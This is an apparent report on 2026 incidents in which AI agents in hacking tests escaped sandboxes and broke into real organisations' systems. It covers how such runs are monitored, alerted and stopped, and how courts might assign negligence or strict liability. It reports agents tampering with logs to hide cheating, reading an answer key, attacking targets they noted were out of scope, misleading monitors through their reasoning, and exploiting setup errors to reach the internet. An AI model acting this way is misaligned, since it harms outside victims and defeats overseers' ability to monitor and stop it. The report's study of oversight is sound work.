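Encryption also hides the content of most traffic, so an operator may see that an agent contacted GitHub but not what it posted there. If the agent goes through a shared server, as OpenAI's agents did, the sandbox's traffic shows only a connection to that server, so the operator also has to watch what leaves the server.

The harness's record of tool calls fills many of these gaps, because it contains every command and its output. Someone reading it can see, for example, an agent draft a message to a stranger. The record is less useful once the agent starts its own program, since one command can launch a script that makes thousands of connections and prints nothing.

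A record is also reliable only if the agent can't edit it. OpenAI found that its agents sometimes tried to tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide their cheating from the automatic grader. None of the attempts to alter the record of their tool use changed the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors read.

System logs record logins, new accounts and changes of privilege on the operator's machines. Unusual requests to OpenAI's identity systems set off the July 19 alert that led the company to discover its role in the Hugging Face break-in. But these logs cover only the operator's own systems, so they could have missed the agents if they had attacked only Hugging Face. OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that no task requires, such as a false password. Almost any use of one is suspicious, so tripwires should cause few false alarms.

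An agent's written reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, as when agents attacking Hugging Face noted that they were probably out of scope. It can also mislead a monitor. Claude Mythos 5 usually explained away the signs that its surroundings were real, so a monitor that trusted its reasoning would often have been falsely reassured. Some models also write down less than others, and a model that cheats without mentioning it is harder to monitor than one that writes out its intention to cheat. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that OpenAI now assesses how easy each model is to monitor, both during training and before release.

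A developer can also run detectors on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it produces text. This requires access to the model itself, which outside evaluators of closed models usually don't have. But the developer may not see the network traffic in a contractor's environment. So when two organisations run a test together, each may be monitoring only part of the run.

### Reviewing, alerting and stopping

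Reviewing the records after a run takes the least effort of any way to use them. Reviewers can take their time and search again when they have better tools, but they can't prevent anything, and they find only what is in the records they search. Anthropic explains that its first review relied on an AI agent's search so that it could disclose incidents quickly, and that the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found those transcripts, which included the January incident, in August while collecting material for METR.

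With live alerts, a program flags suspicious activity during the run and a person decides what to do. Stopping the run automatically removes the wait for that person's decision, but each false alarm ruins a run. So automatic stopping suits signals that rarely have an innocent cause, such as network traffic leaving a sandbox that should be sealed.

The delays in the 2026 cases ranged from minutes to months. The April date for the earliest case Anthropic disclosed in July comes from Willison (2026), and the Australian dates come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

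| Case | Began | Noticed by the operator or developer | Delay | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 at Irregular | January | August | About seven months | A further search of old transcripts |
| Earliest of Anthropic's July disclosures | April | July 23–24 | About three months | A review of old transcripts |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | Mid-August | About eight weeks | A review of old training and test activity |
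| Hugging Face | July 11 (first compromise) | July 19 | Eight days | An alert about OpenAI's own systems |
| AISI | July 25 | July 28 | About three days | An alert about Tor traffic |
| OpenAI search task | September 20 | September 20 | Under 15 minutes | Monitoring of the agent |

The eight-day count for Hugging Face is generous, because the agents had reached the internet on July 8. Hugging Face had already shut them out by the time of the alert.

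Even when a developer notices an incident, the victim may not hear about it. OpenAI found the Australian breach in mid-August but didn't tell the government until September 10, 84 days after the breach. It sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day.

The last row comes from a training run. An agent practising a search task sent questions to an outside chatbot by using a setup error in the domain name lookup service. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later.

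Ciaran Martin, the former NCSC head, told Scientific American that "the common failure" in the summer's otherwise different incidents "was that they weren't being monitored." He is right that nobody was following the agents' actions as they happened, but OpenAI and AISI both had some security monitoring, and it raised an alarm in both cases.

OpenAI and AISI responded very differently to their alerts. OpenAI's responders let the run continue after the alert on June 27, two weeks before the first compromise of Hugging Face. AISI's alert came from general security monitoring not built to follow evaluations, but the team running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes and had contained it within an hour. Better detection would have saved AISI up to three days. On June 27, OpenAI mainly lacked a rule to stop any agent probing the internal network.

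### Why a hacking test sets off so many alarms

In a hacking test, a program that scans other machines, guesses passwords and copies a database may be doing exactly what the operator asked, though on an office network it would almost certainly be an attacker. Irregular says that existing monitoring tools and most classifiers flag most of a model's permitted attacks. Often a permitted attack differs from a forbidden one only in its target, so a monitor needs to be given the scope of each test. The tests also produce too much data for people to read it all, though Irregular considers some manual review necessary.

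The rarity of real incidents makes this worse. Suppose that 1 run in 10,000 goes out of scope, which is about the upper limit of Irregular's figure. A monitor catches 99% of those runs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. (These rates are invented, and few real monitors for hacking tests are likely to do as well.) In 100,000 runs:

- 10 runs go out of scope, and the monitor flags 9.9 of them on average.
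- 99,990 runs stay in scope, and the monitor flags about 1,000 of them.

If *p* is the share of runs that go out of scope, *s* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags, then the chance that a given alert is real is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With these numbers, just under 1% of alerts are real incidents. At 15 minutes per alert, a reviewer would need about 250 hours to find ten of them, and Irregular usually has two or three days for a whole set of simulations. A reviewer who has dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row is also likely to check the next alert less carefully.

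The calculation treats each run as a single decision, but a live monitor may judge every action. If each harmless run has 500 actions and the monitor wrongly flags 1 action in 1,000, it will flag about 39% of harmless runs, assuming its mistakes are independent. To flag only 1% of harmless runs, it could wrongly flag only about 1 action in 50,000.

Smaller tests don't have this problem. At the same 1% error rate per run, AISI's 122 runs would have produced about one false alarm. Agents went out of scope in 10 of those runs, so about nine in ten alerts would have been real. False alarms are therefore a poor reason to leave a test of that size unwatched, especially one with open internet access.

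### Adding a check on destinations

For a large test, the operator can add a second check that compares the addresses each run contacted with a list of allowed addresses. A person sees an alert only if the monitor flagged the run and the run also contacted an unlisted address. If 99% of out-of-scope runs contact an unlisted address, the benefit of the second check depends on how many falsely flagged runs also contact one.

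| Checks used | Real alerts | False alerts | Out-of-scope runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 9.9 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| With address check, 1% of falsely flagged runs contact an unlisted address | 9.8 | 10 | 0.2 |
| With address check, 10% do | 9.8 | 100 | 0.2 |
| With address check, 50% do | 9.8 | 500 | 0.2 |

In the best case, half of the alerts are real and a reviewer can check them all in about five hours, but one more incident is missed in every million runs. The 1% figure is plausible if the network is nearly closed and only an occasional setup error sends harmless traffic outside. An agent on the open internet may download tools from many places, so the 50% figure is more realistic there and the second check is much less useful.

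Checking which addresses an agent contacts can't catch a forbidden action at a permitted address. Kimi K3, for example, read the answer key to its evaluation on GitHub, which was on the approved list.

In a fully sealed test, the address check can work alone, because any connection to the outside is a fault regardless of the agent's other behaviour. The operator can therefore safely let a program stop the run. The open connection that AISI and Irregular wanted for realism has the further disadvantage of making a test harder to watch.

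OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several checks that the company now runs in sequence, starting with detectors on the model's activations, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent and finally people. The detectors run on every token the model produces, so they must use little compute. The later checks can use more because they receive only what the earlier ones pass on. The weakness of this sequence is that an action the detectors miss may never reach the later checks.

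OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model runs it covers. The figure varies widely between tests. At 20%, monitoring would add about $34 to the $168 median run of GPT-6.2 Astra against AISI's hardest range, a modest amount compared with the cost of investigating even a small break-in at an outside company.

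It is harder to establish how well such monitoring works. OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which one of its models had misbehaved during internal use. It reports that new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and that it judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. The cases were already known, so the test has the same hindsight problem as OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), an outside review by METR, found gaps in the monitoring system OpenAI was using up to July 21.

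### When a run has to stop

OpenAI's August rules are meant to prevent another decision like the one on June 27. When monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The responders in June had no default of pausing when in doubt.

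The rule still depends on people to carry it out. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the halt as immediate after 30 minutes, but OpenAI says only that its teams are "expected to pause the activity". In August, OpenAI was still building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

In the September case, an early test of these arrangements, a person was investigating within about 18 minutes of the agent's first contact with the chatbot, but the job kept running for about two and a half hours. If the alert had the highest priority, the responders far exceeded the limit. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers. By November, its research systems automatically stopped a job when they detected that a model had reached the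 internet, according to 日本時事新聞.

Even a response within the time limits can be too slow. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up a concern, and the responders may then take another 30 minutes to decide. The total can reach an hour, about as long as Mythos 5's malicious package was on PyPI. When an agent tries to publish code or write to strangers, the operator needs a block or a review before the action takes effect, because stopping the agent afterwards doesn't undo it.

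### Who can stop it

Stopping a model can also take much longer than deciding to, if the company doesn't know everywhere the model is running. OpenAI ended the active ExploitGym runs soon after it began investigating the July 19 alert, but it took until July 23 to shut down the known workloads using that family of research models. Staff found and shut down another version on July 29.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's central system for tracking every research job in which a model produces output. It can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. The delay comes from stored copies of the permission that each job needs to continue, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. Control Room acts on the servers that run the model, so it doesn't depend on each researcher having written a stop function. If Control Room fails, the models stop too. OpenAI's *Managing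 frontier AI risk*, published in November, makes the system part of the safeguards for research.

When their second message board was new, the July agents posted between six and seven messages a minute. At that rate, they would post about four more messages during a delay of 35 seconds, about 200 during a delay of half an hour and nearly 1,000 during a delay of two and a half hours.

After halting the model's output, responders still have to stop programs it has already started, remove files it has uploaded and cancel passwords it has copied. On July 20, OpenAI's team removed 22 agent-created administrator accounts and disabled 311 package stores that the agents had used for messages. Isolating the machines, as AISI did, at least stops anything still running inside the test from reaching more people.

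In a test run by an outside evaluator, the developer can cut off the model and the evaluator can cut off the network. Each needs to be able to act without the other's agreement, since either may see a problem first. AISI could do much of this alone, and it also disabled its own staff's access to the most capable models.

The developer decides which models get this protection. In August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, which it thought might have critical hacking ability, it required monitoring for every use with tools. By November, the requirement covered all internal use of frontier models with tools. A threshold based on capability makes sense for sandbox escapes, which take skill. It works less well for incidents like Irregular's, where most frontier models could easily break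 into the real company's website, which lacked basic protections. In that case, the open connection was a better reason for monitoring than the model's ability.

The agent can also end a run if the operator gives it a working abort command. The command should end the run promptly and record the reason. An operator who worries that agents will give up too soon can count aborted runs separately and repeat them. The operator should test the command, as well as the network, before the evaluation begins, because a fault in the command may otherwise go unnoticed until an agent tries to use it.

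A failed abort should also alert a person. An agent asking to leave a hacking test doesn't look like a permitted attack. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to stop eight times in January, and an alert on its first attempt might have led someone to check the run before the agent reached a stranger's computer.

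## How would a court decide whether the precautions were reasonable?

If a test agent breaks into a stranger's server, the stranger's most obvious route to compensation is a negligence claim. Negligence is the broadest part of tort law, the civil law under which injured people sue those who harmed them. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage of a kind the law compensates. In the US, claimants must show that their case is more than 50% likely to be true (Choi 2024, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*). No court appears to have decided such a claim over a test agent, so lawyers must reason from older cases.

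### A claim by a stranger

Suppose an agent on a capture-the-flag task breaks into a real courier company's booking server, reads the customer records and leaves. Nothing stops working. The courier spends $80,000 on investigators, new passwords and letters to customers, and then sues the operator.

The courier doesn't need a contract with the operator to establish a *duty*. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property, and that a company owes it to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. They give an example close to the courier's case, in which researchers testing a model have it write a computer worm that escapes through a flaw in the test environment and damages millions of machines. They think the developer could plausibly be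 liable under existing law.

To prove *breach*, the courier has to show the operator took less care than a reasonably prudent operator would have. The standard is objective, so an operator can't excuse itself by saying it hadn't heard of a commonly used technique. Choi adds that the operator wouldn't have to use cutting-edge research that few people have put into practice.

*Causation* has two parts. The first is whether the break-in would have happened even with the precaution. For the incidents at Irregular, this is fairly easy to answer, because closing the connection would have prevented them. OpenAI could argue that another repair to its package server would have made no difference, since its agents got out again within two days of the last repair. But that argument would not apply to the simpler precaution of cutting the server's internet connection.

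The second part excludes harm that is too remote or unforeseeable. Choi doubts that an operator could escape liability by arguing that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation. In Choi's view, whoever sends out a volatile system without proper controls probably remains responsible for it, even if nobody could have predicted exactly what it would do.

The courier also has to find out whom to sue. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, points out that the companies behind the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents held the main records of what happened. A victim may therefore be unable to identify who broke in unless the operator comes forward.

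### When the only loss is money

*Damage* is the courier's hardest problem. Negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property, and a stranger usually can't recover for "pure economic loss", meaning lost money that doesn't result from bodily injury or property damage. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared a report on a client, and a lender who relied on it lost money. New York's highest court refused to compensate the lender, who had no special relationship with the accountants. Choi explains that courts fear unlimited claims, although a minority allow recovery if they can limit it in some identifiable way.

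The courier could argue that a break-in is an injury to its property. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* considers almost the same case, in which a model repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging it and the company spends heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. The paper concludes that tort law currently offers no remedy, citing *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), where California's Supreme Court held that unwanted emails were not a trespass unless they damaged the computer system or impaired its functioning. A claimant would have a better case if an agent had destroyed its data, and one of Anthropic's models did delete an account.

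Data breaches are an exception to the rule on economic loss, according to Choi. Fathom, an AI governance group, describes negligence claims against companies that held sensitive data and failed to take available precautions, such as encrypting it or fixing known flaws. But the usual defendant is the company that held the data, which here is the courier. The courier could therefore owe its customers money that it can't recover from the operator.

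*Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2026) suggests that a victim could also sue under English law for trespass to goods, or for misuse of private information if an agent took personal data. In a 2026 case, an English court found Saudi Arabia liable in trespass for infecting a critic's phones with spyware. That intrusion was deliberate, and no current case covers an unintended one.

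### Weak passwords and hired contractors

An operator would probably point to the courier's own security. According to *Anthropic AI Breaches 3 Firms in Cyber Test* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, Claude got into real companies' systems through weaknesses such as poor passwords and pages that required no login. In England and most US states, a court reduces a claimant's damages by the claimant's share of the fault. If the courier were 25% at fault, it would receive $60,000 of its $80,000. In a few states, a claimant who was partly at fault receives nothing.

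In most places, a victim's weak security is unlikely to excuse the operator completely. Weak security is common on the internet, and the operator set the agent to look for it, so the operator should expect that an agent that escapes will find it.

Hiring a contractor complicates the claim further, because a company is normally liable for its employees' negligence but not for an independent contractor's. Choi warns that AI companies might outsource work for this reason. But the company is still liable for its own carelessness in choosing, instructing or checking the contractor. Anthropic, for example, would be responsible for the prompt it wrote and for not checking the connection, whatever Irregular did wrong.

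Courts also hold that some duties can't be delegated, particularly when the work is dangerous without special precautions. Testing an agent's hacking skills with its safeguards off seems a good candidate for that rule. If a court agreed, the developer would be liable for the contractor's negligence as well as its own. The two companies can decide by contract which of them ultimately pays, but that doesn't limit what the courier can claim.

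In *When AI goes rogue*, the Scottish law firm BTO says responsibility may be shared among the developer, the tester, the host and any third party that left systems or credentials exposed. Ramakrishnan would hold a for-profit testing firm liable alongside the developer if the firm's failures were serious enough, but suggests that courts might require proof of gross negligence before holding companies other than developers liable, and might protect non-profit safety testers entirely. Under that approach, the courier's chances could depend on what kind of organisation ran the test.

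### Why hacking offences fit badly

A person who did what these agents did could face criminal charges, but hacking offences depend on what the accused knew or intended. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation, and the UK's Computer Misuse Act requires the accused to *know* that the access is unauthorised. An operator that believes its test is sealed does not intend the break-in or know about it.

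An agent's written reasoning may show that it recognised a target as out of scope, but that doesn't establish what anyone at the company knew. Ramakrishnan thinks a court could conceivably find a violation of the US act if it treated the model itself as capable of breaking the law, which would be a large step. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports calls for a prosecution in Australia, where prosecutors would probably face the same difficulty.

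The mismatch also affects the courier's claim. The US act lets victims sue, and its definition of loss includes the cost of responding to an intrusion, which covers the courier's $80,000, but the act requires intent. Negligence requires only carelessness, but it probably doesn't cover this kind of loss.

### The lawsuits so far

Two plaintiffs have sued over the Hugging Face attack. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, filed the first suit on September 29, 2026. The suit relies on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly" causes access without permission. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST accuses OpenAI's staff of acting with actual knowledge or wilful blindness.

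LASST also cites a California law, in force since January, that stops defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". That should help with causation, but it doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew of the break-in. The claim of wilful blindness is stronger, because OpenAI's responders had seen agents getting into the company's own network two weeks earlier. Still, ignoring that warning is closer to carelessness than to knowing that agents were inside Hugging Face.

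Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST is seeking court orders against further unauthorised access, not damages, and that it bases its right to sue on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the incident. LASST's founder said it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not taking action. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

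California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. It calls the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab faces.

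Neither suit over Hugging Face is a negligence claim. By early December, neither appeared to have produced a ruling, and nobody appeared to have sued over the incidents at Irregular. Florida did plead negligence and strict liability against OpenAI in June, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), but that case is about ChatGPT. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026). The question may stay open for some time because, as Van der Merwe and colleagues note, most viable tort claims settle before judgment and the rest can take years.

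### Learned Hand's test

When a negligence case does reach judgment, the main dispute is likely to be about breach. Courts consider how likely the harm was, how serious it would be and how burdensome further precautions were. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. A precaution is due if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. (If the precaution only reduces the risk, *P* should be the reduction.)

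The case concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was away. Hand used the formula to assess the care taken by the barge's owner, who was claiming compensation for its loss. A court could therefore also apply it to a courier that could have set a stronger password at almost no cost.

Anthropic's July figures can be used for a rough calculation. Models reached real organisations in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 4.3 per 100,000. If *p* is that rate and runs are independent, the chance of at least one such run in 10,000 is

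1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.35

Suppose a $20,000 check on the sandbox's outgoing connections would have removed this risk. Reasonable care required the check if it cost less than 0.35 × *L*, which is true when *L* is more than about $57,000. The courier lost $80,000, so on these figures the operator was negligent.

That result is sensitive to its assumptions. Four of the six runs involved attacks on the same company, so they probably weren't independent. Counting three separate incidents instead of six runs nearly doubles the threshold. Six is also a small number for estimating a rate, and a stronger model might break out of its task far more often. The table shows how much the result changes under different assumptions.

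| Assumption | Chance of at least one incident in 10,000 runs | Loss above which the $20,000 check is due |
|---|---|---|
| Six independent runs | 35% | $58,000 |
| Three incidents instead of six runs | 19% | $104,000 |
| Low end of the 95% range for six runs | 14% | $138,000 |
| High end of the 95% range for six runs | 60% | $33,000 |
| A model with ten times the rate | 99% | $20,300 |

If the loss is $80,000, the operator should have paid for the check under three of these assumptions but not under the other two. The true uncertainty is wider because runs that share an environment share its faults. Anthropic's first search also missed the transcripts that contained the January incident, so neither the six nor the 141,006 is a complete count.

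Nobody knows *L* either. The companies involved haven't published their costs, and *L* should be the average loss that the operator could have expected beforehand, which may differ greatly from what one victim lost. If 1 break-in in 100 cost $10 million and the others cost $80,000 each, the average would be about $179,000. The check would then be due on every row of the table. (These losses are invented.)

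The formula gives a much clearer answer for cheap precautions. If an engineer could test the connection from inside the sandbox for $200, the formula would require the test once the expected loss from a break-in passed about $600. Almost any break-in costs more than that, so the courier wouldn't need an exact value for *P* or *L*. A $2 million set of physically separate computers would be required only above about $5.8 million at the same 35% risk. The case for buying them depends on the chance of a disaster, and the 2026 incidents provide little evidence about that.

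*B* also includes any loss of realism or usefulness that the precaution causes in the test. Checking for an open connection doesn't make a test less realistic if the operator meant it to be offline, which is how Anthropic described its test in the prompts. AISI could argue that closing the connection it had opened on purpose would have made its results less useful. That argument would be harder to make against live monitoring, which would have left the agents' access unchanged.

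### Common practice

Operators will probably defend themselves by saying that everyone in the field tests this way. Hand addressed that argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm off the American east coast. A working radio would have warned their crews of the weather, but few tug owners supplied one at the time. Hand accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but he held the owners liable because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. For some precautions, he wrote, "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

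Courts generally treat a failure to follow the industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence, according to Van der Merwe and colleagues. Following them is generally weaker evidence of reasonable care.

A court would probably give some weight to AISI's remark that testing with reduced safeguards is common practice, since filters can distort the score. But the remark doesn't justify leaving the agents unwatched on the open internet. AISI used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so a claimant could cite its own practice against it.

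There may also not be much of a custom. Few organisations run tests like these, and four of the largest developers used the same contractor, Irregular. If all four had unchecked connections, that may show only that Irregular set up its tests the same way each time. OpenAI's complaint that every major lab has the same problem is even weaker evidence of custom, because it describes how widespread the danger is, not what precautions the labs take against it.

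Courts judge doctors and lawyers mostly by the customs of their profession, and they accept minority schools of thought. Choi suggests that this standard may suit AI developers, because their methods change quickly and people disagree about which are reasonable. Under this more lenient standard, proof that an operator followed an established custom would usually be enough. Experts would have to testify about what the custom was, though, and a court could still impose liability for obviously unacceptable practices. An operator that tells an agent it is offline without testing the connection might well fail even this standard.

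### Foreseeability after a disclosure

A reasonable operator only has to guard against harm it could foresee. Foreseeability concerns the general kind of harm, so it would be enough for the courier to show that an operator could have expected an agent to attack some outsider's computer, even if no one expected an attack on a courier.

Each public incident makes the next one easier to foresee. UK Human Rights Blog suggests that OpenAI may not have been negligent if it couldn't reasonably have known about the flaw in its software, but the publicity may make later escapes foreseeable and negligent. That view is generous to OpenAI, which had private warnings in May and June. A court would consider what each operator actually knew as well as what was public.

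The date OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, July 21, 2026, matters for other operators. AISI started its comparison of cyber ranges four days later. It helps AISI very little to argue that its test was different because its agents didn't have to break out to get online. An agent with an open connection needs less skill to reach a stranger's systems than one that has to break out first, and the disclosure had just shown what an agent might do once it reached them.

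An operator in December could hardly argue that an attack on an outsider was unforeseeable. The danger wasn't entirely new to lawyers even before July, since van der Merwe and colleagues had published their example of the escaping worm in 2024.

A company that investigates an incident and publishes the results gives future claimants evidence that it knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of liability can discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks, which is especially troubling because society relies on those companies to discover them. US courts reduce this problem slightly because they generally don't allow a claimant to prove negligence by pointing to a precaution that the defendant adopted after the accident. An operator can therefore improve its sandbox without admitting fault, but the rule gives much less protection to a published account of what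 went wrong.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the courier wouldn't have to prove carelessness. The classic English case is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). Rylands had a reservoir built for a cotton mill, and the water burst through old shafts beneath it and flooded Fletcher's mine. Rylands hadn't known the shafts connected with the mine, but had to pay anyway. One of the judges, Lord Blackburn, reasoned that people who bring onto their land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" must keep it in at their own risk.

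An AI agent in a sandbox seems to fit that description, but courts have since narrowed the rule. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather*, the House of Lords held that the defendant must have been able to foresee the type of harm, but not necessarily how it would happen. English courts now treat *Rylands* as a branch of private nuisance that covers isolated escapes from land. UK Human Rights Blog offers a reason to extend it to AI, which is that a victim may be unable to prove what went wrong inside an opaque system. But it describes an extension as unlikely because most of the reported incidents could support a negligence claim.

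American courts impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite. In deciding which activities qualify, they consider how great the risk is, whether reasonable care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that advanced AI belongs in this category. Developers themselves say that models are rapidly getting better at hacking and that safeguards will always be imperfect, so some risk to other people's computers remains however careful a developer is. Strict liability would also spare juries from interpreting the latest research and stop AI companies from passing their costs on to everyone else.

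Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to physical injury and property damage. The courier would therefore face much the same obstacle as in a negligence claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts are very reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities.

The 2026 incidents give Porcaro's argument mixed support. The incidents at Irregular and OpenAI look like accidents that ordinary care over network connections could have prevented. The argument is stronger for a test that needs a live connection, or for an agent able to break out of a well-maintained virtual machine, as one did in the Trail of Bits experiment.

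The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects how many tests operators run. An operator that expects to pay only when it is careless will buy the $20,000 check if the formula requires it, but can ignore the remaining risk. Under strict liability, it also pays for harm from that remaining risk, so it has a reason to look for precautions a court would not think to require and to run dangerous tests less often.

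Fewer tests may not be a good thing, however. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it accounts better for benefits to people other than the developer, and safety testing has many of those. A developer that had to pay for every accident but captured only part of the benefit might test too little. Choi adds that strict liability encourages developers to use what they know about preventing harm, but works only as a penalty if they don't know how to prevent it at reasonable cost.

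Companies have an incentive to stay quiet under both negligence and strict liability. Ramakrishnan finds the problem worse in one respect under negligence and in another under strict liability. That makes sense, because what a company knew about a risk matters most when the claimant must prove carelessness, while under strict liability, revealing that the company's agent caused the harm can be enough to make the company liable.

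Product liability, which is partly strict, is unlikely to help. Ramakrishnan points out that it can't cover models that escape from internal testing. It mostly applies to products a company has put on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### The malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan proposes a compromise between negligence and strict liability. A claimant who shows that a model clearly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The jury could find for the claimant but wouldn't have to, and the developer could still try to show that it had taken reasonable care.

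The idea extends existing law. In many US states, an obvious malfunction can serve as evidence that a product was defective. Negligence law has a similar rule, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), for accidents that ordinarily happen only when someone has been careless. Ramakrishnan suggests defining a malfunction in an AI model either as behaviour that would be a serious and harmful crime or intentional tort if a person did it, or as behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation held by users or third parties.

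The proposal would help claimants most by reducing the cost of proving their case. The courier would normally need an expert to explain what the operator should have done differently, and few people know enough to do that. Many of them have worked for the leading developers or may still own shares in them. Independent testing organisations depend on the same companies for access to their models, so they have a reason not to testify against those companies.

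Breaking into a courier's server would seem to meet the first definition, but in a hacking test the operator has asked for an attack, and a human security tester who attacked the wrong company by honest mistake might not be committing a crime. The definition fits Claude Opus 4.7 better, because it recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. A court would have to decide how far to trust a model's written reasoning on that point. The second definition avoids this difficulty, because strangers can reasonably expect not to have their computers broken into during someone else's test, whatever the agent believed.

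The doctrine would only help to prove breach, so the courier would still have to overcome the rule against pure economic loss. To overcome it, Ramakrishnan proposes a new duty on developers to take care not to create and release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or crime if a person did it. The argument is partly that developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and partly that the developer made the agent and its tendencies. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank over money that outsiders lost to an employee's fraud, because the bank knew or should have known that the employee might commit fraud. A developer's relationship with its agent is arguably closer than a bank's with its employee, and the developer's own test results may show what the agent tends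 to do.

The two proposals are aimed at developers and fit a misconfigured test at a contractor less well. The agent's conduct can suggest that someone was careless, but not whether it was the developer that trained the model or the contractor that left the connection open. The courier would still need the contractor's network settings and any agreement between the two companies about internet access.

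## What do labs, evaluators and security agencies now prescribe?

A court deciding what a prudent operator would have done usually looks for written standards. Several have appeared since July 2026. OpenAI announced new rules for its own research on August 18, and Anthropic set conditions for outside testers on August 31. AISI reported on October 1 what it had changed after its incident, and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the agency responsible for Australia's cyber security, issued guidance on November 12. None of these is law, but if a case like the courier's came to court, the courier could cite them as evidence of what a careful operator does.

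### The Australian guidance

ASD's *Securing AI testing environments* covers higher-risk tests, in which an agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or the model runs with reduced safeguards. It doesn't cover agents in everyday use. It is mainly for senior leaders who authorise these tests, such as chief information security officers, in government and in businesses of every size. ASD presents it as guidance, so ignoring it doesn't by itself break the law.

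ASD's definition of a testing harness includes the software and the monitoring, workflows and infrastructure that control a test. Under that definition, the operator also had to secure the abort command that failed when Claude Opus 4.6 tried to use it in January.

One of the four key actions in the guidance is threat modelling, which means working out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. On July 7, AISI published an exercise in which it used AI models to look for misconfigurations in its research platform. Threat modelling would have helped AISI more, because the agents that went out of scope later that month used a connection AISI had deliberately opened for downloading tools. AISI needed to consider what else an agent could do with that connection.

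ASD also recommends limiting an agent's permissions and using short-lived credentials. OpenAI's first message board began with a login that let agents write files when they only needed to download them. A read-only login would have prevented that. Short-lived credentials are harder to get right. At Hugging Face, agents gained administrator-level access less than 13 hours after running their first commands on a server, so a password that expires after a week would have made little difference.

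Operators should also test their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure they can isolate systems or stop a test. OpenAI needed three days in July to shut down the known workloads using its research models, then found another version six days later. A rehearsal might have shown beforehand that nobody had a complete list.

Finally, ASD tells operators to fix vulnerabilities and learn from incidents and earlier evaluations. Almost any operator would claim to do this, so a court would want to know how quickly it acted. OpenAI, for example, left a publicly known kernel flaw unpatched for weeks.

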